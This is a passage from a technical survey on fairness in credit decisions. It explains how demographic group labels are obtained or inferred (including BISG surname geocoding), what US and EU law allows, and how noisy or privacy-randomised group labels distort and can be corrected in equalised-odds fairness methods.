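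Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, adapt a guarantee from that work. Suppose the curve's value is within γ of 0 or 1 for every person in the training data, and the relaxed gap in approval rates is at most ε. They state that the actual gap in the data is then at most ε + γ. This limit is slightly too low; the correct one is (ε + γ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.25 and ε = 0, a gap of one third is possible. The difference hardly matters when γ is small. With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the limits are 0.070 and 0.074. The greater difficulty is meeting the condition, which fails if even one person's score is too close to the cut-off.

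Khatti and colleagues also recommend imposing the limit as a hard constraint. Many researchers instead add a penalty for unfairness to the training loss, because standard software can handle it. Finding the right size of penalty takes many training runs, and in Khatti and colleagues' experiments, a penalty large enough to reduce the gap further could sharply reduce accuracy, while a hard constraint reduced it less. They focus on approval rates and expect the approach to extend easily to equalised odds, but that requires estimating the constraint within each combination of group and outcome. The bounded curve also makes the problem non-convex, so training may settle on a solution that is fair but not the most accurate one.

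Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that researchers have analysed many algorithms for training neural networks under fairness constraints, but none has become standard. They built a benchmark from American census data and used it to compare three recently proposed algorithms that nobody had implemented before.

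Theorists continue to look for special cases with exact solutions. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) designs a compressed version of the data that keeps as much information about the outcome as possible. When the compressed data are only weakly related to the group, the problem becomes approximately quadratic and sometimes has a closed-form solution. But the paper assumes that the original features are independent of the group once the outcome is known. This assumption removes the hard part of the problem, because any predictor based on those features alone then satisfies equalised odds.

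An imperfect training method matters less to a bank that can use group labels at decision time, because the bank can correct the remaining gap with a loss of accuracy that Lemma 4 limits. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) uses the game of Agarwal and colleagues for the first step of the two-step procedure and a modified correction for the second. The correction is necessary even with a perfect solver, because the game is a form of constrained training and can leave a larger gap on new data.

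## Where group labels come from and how they go wrong

All the methods described so far need correct group labels. When some labels are wrong, the damage depends on whose labels they are as well as on how many. The invented bank approves 320 of the 400 men who would repay and 120 of the 200 women who would, so the true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points. Suppose its records list 40 of those 200 women as men. The flip rate (the probability that a recorded label differs from the true one) is then 20% for these women, whichever 40 they are. The measured difference, however, varies widely:

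| Women recorded as men | Measured rate, men | Measured rate, women | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at random (24 approved, 16 refused) | 344/440 = 78.2% | 96/160 = 60.0% | 18.2 |
| 40 whom the bank approved | 360/440 = 81.8% | 80/160 = 50.0% | 31.8 |
| 40 whom the bank refused | 320/440 = 72.7% | 120/160 = 75.0% | −2.3 |

Real errors are rarely this extreme, but they are often related to the bank's decisions, in ways that depend largely on how the organisation got its labels.

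### Asking people and observing them

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish between asking people for their group, having someone else judge it, and inferring it statistically. Asking people probably gives the most accurate labels, and they then know what the organisation holds about them. Among labelling errors, writing or typing mistakes are the closest to random flips, which are unrelated to anything else about the person.

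The main problem with asking people for their group is that many don't answer. The estimated error rates are still accurate if, among people with the same group and outcome, those who answer are as likely to be approved as those who don't. But suppose the bank approves 120 of the 200 women who would repay, and 80% of the approved women answer but only 50% of the refused women do. The bank then has answers from 96 approved women and 40 refused women, so it estimates women's true positive rate as 71% instead of 60%. If men's answers are unrelated to the decision, the measured difference from men's rate falls from 20 points to 9. Such selective non-response is likely, because people who expect discrimination have the most reason not to answer. Andrus and Villeneuve cite the dating app Grindr, where far fewer users shared their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics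 firms.

People may also give false answers deliberately, and post-hoc correction can reward them for it. At the invented bank, a man the model approves has a 75% chance of keeping his loan, while a woman it approves always keeps hers. If the bank relies on what applicants tell it, the man improves his chances by ticking "woman". Some organisations instead randomise the answers themselves to protect privacy, so they know the flip rate.

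Observation means that a clerk or a paid labeller judges a person's group from a face, a photograph or a text. It leaves fewer blanks than asking people but is less accurate, and it costs too much for large datasets. It can't work for some attributes, such as sexuality in photographs of faces. Observers also misjudge some faces and names more often than others, so their mistakes depend on features.

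However, whether a label is wrong depends on what it is used for. Someone's own racial identity may differ from the race that strangers usually see, and Andrus and Villeneuve point out that self-reported labels can miss discrimination based on perceived race. An auditor studying face-to-face interviews might reasonably prefer labels assigned by observers.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

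Organisations without recorded labels often use predicted group labels, also called proxies. The most widely used method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). According to *Imputing Race*, citations to it more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. It works in four steps:

1. Look up the surname in a Census Bureau table to find what share of people with that name belong to each race.
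2. Look up the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood.
3. For each race, multiply the two shares and divide by that race's share of the national population.
4. Scale the results so that they add up to 100%.

In symbols, with R for race, S for surname and G for location:

P(R | S, G) ∝ P(R | S) · P(R | G) / P(R)

The surname table and the neighbourhood figures both reflect how common each race is nationally, so multiplying them without the division would count that information twice.

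The surname and neighbourhood in the example below are invented. The national shares come from the 2020 census, as reported in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026), with the remainder grouped as "other".

| | Surname | Neighbourhood | Nation | Surname × neighbourhood ÷ nation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 25% | 57.8% | 0.216 | 9.6% |
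| Black | 40% | 60% | 12.1% | 1.983 | 87.7% |
| Hispanic | 3% | 9% | 18.7% | 0.014 | 0.6% |
| Asian | 1% | 2% | 5.9% | 0.003 | 0.1% |
| Other | 6% | 4% | 5.5% | 0.044 | 1.9% |

The surname alone gives a 40% chance that the person is Black, and the neighbourhood alone gives 60%. Together they give 88%, because both figures are far above the Black share of the national population, which is 12%.

The same surname in a neighbourhood that is 80% white, 8% Black, 6% Hispanic, 3% Asian and 3% other gives probabilities of 69% white and 26% Black. A bank that records each person's most likely race will label everyone with this surname in the neighbourhood as white, although about a quarter of them are Black. Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods may well differ from other Black applicants in income and in how often the bank approves them. These errors therefore depend on features and can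 widen the measured gap, like those in the second row of the first table. Dasanaike and Imai confirm that BISG overstates the white share of the population in wealthy areas.

BISG also assumes that surname and location are independent among people of the same race. This can fail, for example, when one census category combines groups that tend to have different surnames and often live in different places, such as Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) shows that dependence between surname and location biases the predictions for minority subpopulations, and proposes a correction that uses additional data.

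### How accurate the guesses are

*Addressing census data problems in race imputation* (Imai, 2022) measures BISG's accuracy for each group by the area under the ROC curve, which is 91.9% for Hispanic people, 91.7% for Black people, 89.8% for white people, 82.2% for Asian people and 59.0% for everyone else. The figure for Asian people, for example, is the chance that BISG gives a randomly chosen Asian person a higher probability of being Asian than it gives a randomly chosen person of another race. Guessing would score 50%.

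The Asian figure rises to 91.4% when the calculation includes only people in census blocks with a non-zero count for their group. If the census counted no Asian residents in a block, BISG multiplies by zero and gives everyone there a zero probability of being Asian, whatever their surname.

Rare surnames cause another problem, because the 2020 table lists only the 156,620 surnames that at least 100 people share, which cover about 90% of the population. For everyone else, BISG can use only the neighbourhood. In voter records from North Carolina and Florida, where people report their own race, Dasanaike and Imai found that the table lacked the surnames of 16–18% of Asian voters, 10–12% of Hispanic voters and 6–11% of white voters. For the Asian and Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames, BISG did barely better than a baseline that ignores names and addresses.

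They train a neural network on numerical representations that give similar names similar values, so that it can estimate race for names it has never seen. The version that uses first, middle and last names together improved predictions most. *LSTM+Geo with xgBoost Filtering* (Chalavadi, Pastor and Leitch, 2025) also uses a neural network that combines names with location. This network classified 88.7% of people correctly in a large voter dataset, compared with 82.9% for BISG.

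Overall percentages like these can hide poor results for small groups. About 65% of the voters in Dasanaike and Imai's sample are white, so labelling everyone white would be right about 65% of the time but wrong for every minority voter. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) found that accuracy also varies substantially between states, so a bank can't assume that a published figure applies to its own customers.

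### Labels held by someone else, or by nobody

A third party can hold labels that a company would rather not see. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta began working with the polling company YouGov after settling a lawsuit over discriminatory advertising. YouGov asks users about their race outside Meta's platforms. Secure multiparty computation, which calculates totals from encrypted data, protects individual answers.

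This arrangement protects privacy better than an ordinary survey and may persuade more people to answer, but it can't correct a false answer or fill in a missing one. Labels borrowed from another dataset can also be wrong or missing. Researchers studying tax audits matched American tax records to voter registrations that include race, which gave them labels only for taxpayers they could find on the voter rolls.

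Many organisations have no group labels. Andrus and Villeneuve report that legal and policy teams usually advise against collecting them, partly because a company that discovers discrimination and fails to fix it may be liable.

### What the law allows in the United States

American lenders generally may not ask credit applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. This section is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Among the exceptions, a form may offer an optional title such as Ms. or Mr., and a lender may ask about these characteristics to test its own compliance if it tells applicants that they don't have to answer. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) created the self-testing exception while keeping the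 general ban for credit other than mortgages.

For loans to buy or refinance a main home, however, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask about ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. If an applicant declines to answer, the lender must record their ethnicity, race and sex, as far as possible, from visual observation or surname. Video applications count as in-person ones, but lenders needn't follow up blank answers on ordinary web forms. One mortgage dataset can therefore mix self-reports, observations, guesses from surnames and missing values, each with its own kind of error, so analysts should at least record which type each entry is.

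The CFPB changed Regulation B twice in 2026, according to its summary page, *12 CFR Part 1002*. A rule of 22 April states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group. The rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as eligibility criteria for special purpose credit programs, which serve disadvantaged groups, and narrows the ban on discouraging applicants. It took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

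The ban on asking is not among the listed changes, but lenders now have less reason to seek labels. The threat of disparate-impact claims encouraged them to test for unequal results, and one of the few grounds on which they could ask an applicant's race or sex was to determine eligibility for a special purpose program. The rule's future is uncertain, as the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged it in federal court on 29 October, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

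The other rule, dated 1 May, reduces the data that lenders must collect about small-business loans. It exempts some types of loan and drops the detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity. Lenders must comply from 1 January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

### What the law allows in the European Union

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* extended the exception, now in Article 4a, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems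 and models. Its recitals give the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could exclude some groups from public services.

The exception applies only where processing is strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main safeguards: synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the organisation must limit re-use, keep the data secure, and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities had asked for a narrow exception of this kind in January. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that many of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, but Article 4a lets providers start checking for bias before then.

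These conditions are easier to meet when a company uses the labels only to audit a model or constrain its training, because it can then delete them. Post-hoc correction needs the label of every new applicant for as long as the model is in use, which is hard to reconcile with deletion. Constrained training looks legally safer for special categories such as ethnic origin, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

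### The dispute over collecting and inferring labels

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that more data is not always the answer, though they don't oppose all collection of group labels. Their most immediate concern is privacy. A record of someone's religion or ethnicity can enable the discrimination it was meant to reveal, and government agencies increasingly obtain data from companies. Encryption and third-party storage reduce the risk that anyone learns a particular person's group, but they don't protect people from inferences based on other people's data. For example, American immigration authorities bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

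Misclassification harms people directly as well as distorting statistics. Software that infers gender from appearance regularly misclassifies transgender and non-binary people, who may never learn that a company has labelled them. Keeping predicted labels as probabilities, using them only for group totals and never assigning anyone a single label would partly address this harm. Dasanaike and Imai favour probabilities for a statistical reason: treating a person's most likely race as their true race can severely bias estimates of disparity. Using probabilities does not address the objection that nobody should infer race or gender without consent.

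The objection to fixed categories is harder to answer. BISG can use only the categories in the census, so it can't show whether a model treats Vietnamese and Japanese Americans differently. Identities also change over time and with context. Organisations can offer more categories and let people update their answers, but comparing error rates requires putting people into groups, and smaller groups give less precise estimates. The CFPB's decision to drop detailed racial subcategories saves lenders work but hides differences within the broad groups.

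Organisations may also use the data for a purpose other than the original one. In 2019 the US government developed a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020 the government told prison authorities to use the same tool to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. A company that holds the labels can also choose the definition of fairness that makes its system look best. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest data trusts and cooperatives, in which the people who supply the data, or an independent trustee, control how others use it. They concede that companies are unlikely to take part unless someone forces them to. The 2026 changes to American lending rules make that less likely to happen in the United States.

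Missing labels also make harm to particular groups harder to detect. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American state and local records omitted race, which hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until data collection and inference improved. Companies without labels often learn about discrimination only when the people affected complain publicly.

Considering how many labels each purpose needs can narrow much of the disagreement. Detecting a ten-point gap takes about 650 people in each of the four cells, according to the earlier power calculation. A bank could get these labels from a voluntary survey run by a third party that then deletes the responses, although it would still have to deal with non-response. Elzayn and colleagues combine a small labelled sample with BISG probabilities for everyone else. The objections are much stronger against a correction that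 requires every applicant's label indefinitely.

### What a method has to assume

No method can make up for bad labels without an assumption about how they went wrong, and the data often can't show whether that assumption is true.

| Kind of label error | Typical source | What a method must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Clerical mistakes | Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors are unrelated to the model's decision, and the flip rates are known or can be estimated |
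| Deliberate randomisation | Privacy schemes | The flip rates are known exactly, and people follow the scheme |
| Selective non-response | Voluntary questions, third-party surveys, matched records | Within each group-outcome cell, answering is unrelated to the model's decision, or recorded features explain the relationship |
| Errors that depend on features | Observation, BISG and other predictions | The predicted probabilities are accurate for the people in question, and their relationship to the model's decisions is known, limited or measurable on a labelled sample |
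| Deliberate misreporting | Questions whose answers affect the decision or expose people to harm | The share of false answers has a known limit, or people have no reason to lie |
| Total absence | Legal bans, company policy | The groups that need protection are large enough, or can be identified from features or from the model's mistakes |

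## Group labels flipped at random

Label flips that are unrelated to anything else about a person make the two recorded groups more alike than the true groups, so error rates look more equal than they are. The distortion follows a simple formula, so a bank that knows how often its records are wrong can correct for it.

### How far random flips shrink a gap

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, describe such errors with the mutually contaminated model, which comes from research on wrong outcome labels. It treats each recorded group as a mixture of the true groups:

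recorded women = (1 − α) · women + α · men

recorded men = β · women + (1 − β) · men

Here α is the share of recorded women who are really men, and β is the share of recorded men who are really women. Lamy and colleagues write τ for the permitted gap, which Woodworth and colleagues call α. The model assumes that misrecorded people are typical of their true group and that α + β is below 1. If α + β equals 1, both recorded groups have the same proportions of men and women, so the records carry no information about sex.

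For equalised odds, the bank takes one outcome at a time. Among applicants who would repay, the true positive rates of the recorded groups are

recorded women: (1 − α)γ_11 + αγ_10

recorded men: βγ_11 + (1 − β)γ_10

Subtracting one from the other gives

recorded gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

This identity is the basis of the paper's Theorem 2. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the factor is 0.7, so a recorded gap of 0.07 means a true gap of 0.10. A bank that wants a true gap of at most 0.05 must keep the recorded gap to at most 0.035. The theorem and its proof are correct, but a later sentence in the paper reverses the relation. A bank that relied on that sentence would calculate a true gap of 0.049 from a recorded gap of 0.07.

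The formula applies to the invented bank that listed 40 randomly chosen women, out of its 200 creditworthy women, as men. Its 440 recorded men include those 40 women, so β is 1/11 and α is zero. The true difference of 20 percentage points is therefore measured as 18.2.

In that example the flip rate for women is 20% but β is only 9%, because the bank has many correctly recorded men. But when one group is much smaller than the other, many of the people recorded in it can belong to the large group, even if the large group's flip rate is low. The table assumes that 10% of labels are wrong in each group and that the true gap is 0.10.

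| Smaller group's share of repayers | Share of its recorded members who belong to the larger group | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.080 |
| 20% | 31% | 0.067 |
| 5% | 68% | 0.032 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.008 |

The bank can therefore tell little about the damage from an overall flip rate unless it also knows the size of the groups. The mixing rates can also differ between outcomes. If 10% of the people recorded as women at the invented bank are men, then men make up about 13% of the people recorded as women who would repay, because men there repay more often. Lemma 1 in the paper gives the conversion.

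When the true gap between two groups is zero, the recorded gap is also zero, whatever the flip rates. But sampling error grows when the bank estimates the true gap from the recorded one. If the recorded gap is 0.7 times the true gap, an error of 0.02 in the recorded gap becomes an error of almost 0.03 in the true gap, so the bank needs about twice as many records for the same precision.

Random noise in the evidence about outcomes can do much more harm. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) considers a decision based on a noisy signal of the outcome. Suppose the signal is always right for men but wrong for 20% of women, and a bank approves people with probability a after a good signal and b after a bad one. Creditworthy men are then approved at rate a, and creditworthy women at rate 0.8a + 0.2b. These rates are equal only if a = b, which means the bank ignores the signal. If the noise affects both groups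 equally, every rule based on the signal satisfies equalised odds.

### Training with a tighter tolerance

The identity leads to a short algorithm:

1. Estimate α and β.
2. Multiply the tolerance τ by 1 − α − β.
3. Train any fair classifier on the recorded labels with the smaller tolerance.

For equalised odds, the bank does this separately for repayers and defaulters. The classifier must not use the group label as an input, because a wrong record could then change the prediction.

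The learner must also limit the gap between the two groups' rates. The training game of Agarwal and colleagues instead compares each group's rate with the overall rate. The larger of these two differences equals the gap multiplied by the larger group's share. Flips can change the recorded shares, so Lamy and colleagues modified the game for their experiments. They also proved that halving the reduced tolerance is always safe with the original game.

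A bank that can check some of its records can estimate α and β directly. If it contacts 400 recorded women who repaid and 40 turn out to be men, the estimate of α for repayers is 0.10, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Without checked records, it can estimate the rates from the noisy data alone. A common approach is to train a model to predict the recorded group and then look at people whose features leave almost no doubt about their true group. If 10% of the people who are almost certainly women are recorded as men, the flip rate for women is about 10%. This works only if such people exist and their records are wrong as often as everyone else's.

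Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, estimate how many photographs have the wrong group label using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They compare each photograph with two texts, "a photo of a" and "a photo without a", each followed by the recorded group, and count the label as wrong if the second text matches better. This gave an error rate of 2% for a collection of real and faked videos. Their learning method also worked best when they assumed 2%, out of five values from 1% to 5%, but this is indirect evidence because nobody knows the true rate. CLIP's mistakes also affect the estimate, and could distort it more for some groups than for others.

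The effect of a wrong estimate follows from the identity. If the true factor is 0.7 but the bank estimates 0.8, and it wants to limit the true gap to 0.05, it will set a recorded limit of 0.04. The true gap can then reach 0.04/0.7, or 0.057. This is still better than ignoring the label errors, which would allow a gap of 0.071. The same estimation error of 0.1 matters more when the labels are very noisy. If the true factor is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.3, the true gap can exceed its limit by half.

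### Two case studies

Lamy and colleagues tested the algorithm on two datasets after flipping some of the group labels, mainly using a limit on the difference in positive predictions between groups. The first was the COMPAS data on reoffending, with 7,918 people and race as the protected attribute. They flipped 15% of the labels in each group, as an organisation might do to protect privacy. The second contained 3,738 Black and white law students, and the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam. They flipped 20% of the labels in one group and none in the other, to imitate people who conceal their race.

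In both cases, training with the smaller tolerance kept the true gap close to the intended limit, with only slightly more mistakes than training on correct labels. When the noisy labels were used with the original tolerance, the gap clearly exceeded the limit. This is consistent with the identity, which gives a factor of 0.7 for 15% flips in two groups of equal size and so allows a gap up to 43% above the limit. A third approach, trying to repair the labels before training, lost much more accuracy on COMPAS. Results were similar on COMPAS and a set of bank marketing records when the limit applied to the difference in true positive rates.

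On the law school data, the researchers also gave the algorithm inaccurate estimates of the flip rates. Its gap stayed close to that of a classifier trained on correct labels as long as the estimates were reasonably close. Label repair, however, was sensitive to small changes in the estimates.

In tests on Adult, a set of 48,842 American census records, the researchers raised the flip rate from 1% to 48%. At the highest rates, the algorithm's results were far from those with correct labels. At 48%, the factor is only 0.04 even for two groups of equal size, so a tolerance of 0.05 becomes 0.002, which is far below the sampling error in most datasets.

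These experiments support the algorithm, but each result averages only three random splits of the data. The flips were also random by design, so the experiments can't show how often real errors fit the model.

### Correcting a finished model with wrong labels

In the study by Awasthi and colleagues, the bank computes the Hardt correction without accounting for label errors, but it knows each new applicant's true group. This could happen if paid labellers supplied the groups in the old records but staff check each new applicant's documents.

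The paper proves that this cannot increase either gap if two conditions hold:

- **Conditional independence.** Among people with the same outcome and true group, the model's prediction is independent of the recorded label.
- **Limited flips.** For each outcome, the flip rates of the two groups add up to at most 1, and neither rate equals 1.

The second condition is mild, since it allows almost half of the labels in each group to be wrong. The first is more demanding and requires, for example, that the bank approve creditworthy women recorded as men as often as other creditworthy women. The bank can check this on a sample of verified records by comparing approval rates for correctly and incorrectly recorded people within each combination of group and outcome.

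Awasthi and colleagues expect the condition to hold when paid labellers' error rate depends only on the true group. They also consider it plausible when surnames are used to guess race and income is used to predict creditworthiness. That example is less convincing, because people with misleading surnames may also differ in income from the rest of their group.

The condition is weaker than the assumption of Lamy and colleagues in one respect, because it concerns only a single finished model. A learning algorithm searches over many possible rules, and the scaling identity has to hold for all of them.

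Theorem 1 also limits the gap that remains. In terms of the mixing rates for each outcome, it says that

gap after correction ≤ (α + β) × gap before correction

The gap between the recorded groups is a share 1 − α − β of the true gap, and the correction removes at least that share of the true gap. It equalises the approval rates of the recorded groups, but true women can still differ from recorded women, because a share α of the recorded women are men. The correction multiplies this difference by p_11 − p_01, which is at most 1 in size, so the difference cannot grow. This leaves at most a share α of the true gap, and the same argument for men adds at most β.

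Suppose 20% of the invented bank's group labels are wrong at random in every cell. Among repayers, α is then 1/3 and β is 1/9, so at most 44% of the gap in true positive rates can remain.

| | No correction | Correction with 20% of labels wrong | Correction with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in true positive rates | 0.200 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 0.050 | 0.019 | 0 |
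| Mistakes per thousand applicants | 230 | 270 | 300 |
| Chance that a man the model approved loses his loan | 0% | 14% | 25% |

With noisy group labels, the model looks fairer than it is, so the correction changes fewer decisions. At a flip rate of 50%, the model looks perfectly fair, and the correction normally does not change it.

Wrong labels often lead to fewer mistakes than correct ones, because a weaker correction usually reduces accuracy less. Awasthi and colleagues proved this for the case where all four cells are the same size, all flip rates are equal and at most one half, and the model approves repayers more often than defaulters in both groups. They first conjectured that it was true more generally, but then found exceptions. In one simulation, flipping 5% of the labels raised the error rate from 0.400 to 0.407. Fewer mistakes are not a reason to prefer bad labels, since a bank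 with good labels could get a similar result by choosing to permit a gap.

### When the correction makes the gap larger

Lemma 1 of the same paper shows that the guarantee can fail if either condition is not met. In the first counterexample, the four cells are the same size, and the model approves 65% of creditworthy men, 60% of creditworthy women and nobody who would default. The only label errors are among creditworthy men whom the model refused, 15% of whom (about 5% of all creditworthy men) are recorded as women.

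These few errors move refused men from the men's records to the women's. The recorded true positive rates become 69% for men and 57% for women, so an actual gap of 5 points appears to be almost 12. The correction therefore removes about 17% of men's approvals, which leaves creditworthy men with an approval rate of 54%, 6 points below the rate for creditworthy women.

In the other counterexample, the errors are independent, but the flip rates are above one half in both groups. Most people recorded as men are women, so the correction favours the group that already had the advantage. The factor 1 − α − β in the scaling identity becomes negative. Swapping the two labels would solve the problem, but the bank would have to know that most of its records were wrong.

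### Results on drug use and income

Awasthi and colleagues tested the correction on a survey of 1,885 people about drug use. A simple model predicted each person's gender from scores for neuroticism and agreeableness and was wrong 40% of the time. A small neural network used other information to predict whether the person had taken a particular drug in the past decade. The researchers computed the correction from the predicted genders, applied it using the true ones, and averaged the results over 200 random splits of the data.

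For amphetamines, the difference in true positive rates fell from 0.085 to 0.076 and the difference in false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065, while the error rate rose from 0.317 to 0.339. Correct labels would have reduced the differences to 0.043 and 0.027, with an error rate of 0.352. Labels this poor should bring only modest improvements. If men and women are equally common within each outcome, α + β is 0.8 and the theorem guarantees only a one-fifth reduction in each difference.

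Both differences shrank for ten of the 15 drugs, and one of the two grew for the other five. The researchers attribute the increases to small samples, which is plausible because the estimated violation of conditional independence was small for every drug. For cannabis, the difference in false positive rates grew even when they used the correct labels.

The ten successes are less impressive than they seem. For amyl nitrite, crack, heroin, ketamine and solvents, the differences after correction were almost zero, but the error rate nearly equalled the share of people who had used the drug. The corrected classifier must therefore have predicted that almost nobody had used it, which equalises error rates but identifies almost no users.

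The researchers then flipped group labels in four ways on COMPAS and on predictions for 9,768 people from Adult. Two of the methods changed labels only for people whom the model had misclassified, which violates conditional independence. On Adult, a moderate amount of this noise sharply widened the gap. The imbalance in group sizes probably contributed. High-earning men outnumber high-earning women by more than five to one, so relabeling even a small share of the misclassified men as women can greatly change the women's recorded error rate.

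Another simulation modeled a service that loses users from whichever group it serves badly. With ordinary training, one group shrank over time and the model became less accurate for it. The Hardt correction prevented this even when 45% of the labels in each group were wrong.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments show that some training methods tolerate random flips much less well than the theory might suggest. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, train an image classifier to make predictions from features that are nearly independent of the protected attribute. They tested it on CelebA photographs with flipped and missing labels, without changing any settings. The gap here is the difference in positive predictions between groups, in percentage points:

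| Training labels | Gap |
|---|---|
| No fairness method | 52.8 |
| All labels correct | 18.3 |
| 10% flipped | 28.3 |
| 30% flipped | 53.1 |
| 10% missing | 21.8 |
| 30% missing | 28.0 |
| 50% missing | 36.7 |

Flipping 30% of the labels at random removed the whole benefit, although such labels still contain useful information. This may be because the method's settings were held fixed. The method penalises a measure of dependence that behaves like a squared covariance. These flips multiply the covariance by 0.4 and its square by 0.16, so the penalty becomes much weaker unless the researcher increases its weight. A hard limit on the gap, adjusted as Lamy and colleagues recommend, would not have this problem.

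Missing labels did much less harm than flipped ones. Having 30% of labels missing was about as bad as having 10% flipped. An organisation that doubts particular labels might therefore do better to delete them, as long as the people with doubtful labels are not an unusual group.

Wu and colleagues flipped between 10% and 50% of the group labels in three tabular datasets. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between a group's area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the overall AUC, so the results do not directly concern equalised odds. Their method, which allows for a range of possible label errors, had the smallest difference at every noise level. On the Adult dataset with 50% of labels flipped, the difference was 0.032, compared with 0.077 for training without a fairness constraint.

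The method did slightly better with 50% of the labels flipped than with 10%, even though labels in a two-group dataset contain no information about the true groups when half of them are wrong at random. The constraint must be reducing the difference in some way that doesn't depend on knowing the true groups, perhaps by making the model less accurate overall. As a control, Shkabrii and colleagues shuffled all the labels, and the gap returned to 53.4, about the same as with no fairness method.

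*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) presents a method that penalises differences between groups' misclassification risks instead of limiting the gap. Dentcheva and Tian list inaccurate group labels among the data problems that call for robust methods, and report that their classifier copes well with corrupted data.

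### More than two groups

The scaling identity applies to two groups. With three or more, each recorded group can contain people from all the others, so a single factor no longer describes the distortion. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that when an audit estimates the effect of race by regression, misrecorded labels turn each recorded group's estimated effect into an average of the true effects, weighted by each true group's share of the people recorded in that group.

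Random label errors can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a bank approves 80% of creditworthy white applicants and 60% each of creditworthy Black and Hispanic applicants. If 30% of the creditworthy applicants recorded as Black are white, and the Hispanic records are correct, the recorded approval rates are 66% for Black applicants and 60% for Hispanic applicants. An auditor would find a six-point gap between two groups that the bank approves at the same rate.

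*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) extends training to several attributes with more than two values each, and to labels that are still noisy when the classifier makes decisions. It uses information about the noise to build new fairness constraints from the recorded labels. The bank then needs to know how often members of each group are recorded as members of each other group, which means six rates for three groups and twelve for four. Some of these rates will be estimated from very few people because some groups are small.

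## Group labels randomised for privacy or withheld by some people

An organisation can also flip group labels on purpose. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a survey method called randomised response, in which chance decides whether each person's answer is true or false, so a single answer reveals little about the person who gave it. But the organisation sets the odds, so it knows the flip rate exactly and can correct statistics based on many answers.

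Mozannar and colleagues adapted the two-step procedure to group labels randomised for privacy, and also considered what happens when people can choose not to give their group. Two of them, Mesrob Ohannessian and Nathan Srebro, had also worked on the 2017 paper.

### Randomised response

Local differential privacy measures how much protection such a scheme gives. A scheme has privacy level ε if, for any label and any two groups, a member of one group is at most e^ε times as likely to send that label as a member of the other. "Local" means the label is randomised before the person sends it, so the organisation never holds the true one. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and at ε = 0 the organisation learns nothing about the person's group from the label.

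With |A| groups, a person sends the true label with probability

π = e^ε / (|A| − 1 + e^ε)

and each false label with probability π̄ = 1 / (|A| − 1 + e^ε). With two groups and ε = 1, people send the true label 73% of the time. If half of all applicants are women, someone who reads "woman" in a file can be only 73% sure that it is right. With six groups and the same ε, people send the true label 35% of the time and each false one 13% of the time.

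The protection also requires each person to randomise once and reuse the answer. Someone who drew a new answer for every loan application would gradually reveal their group, because the true label would come up most often.

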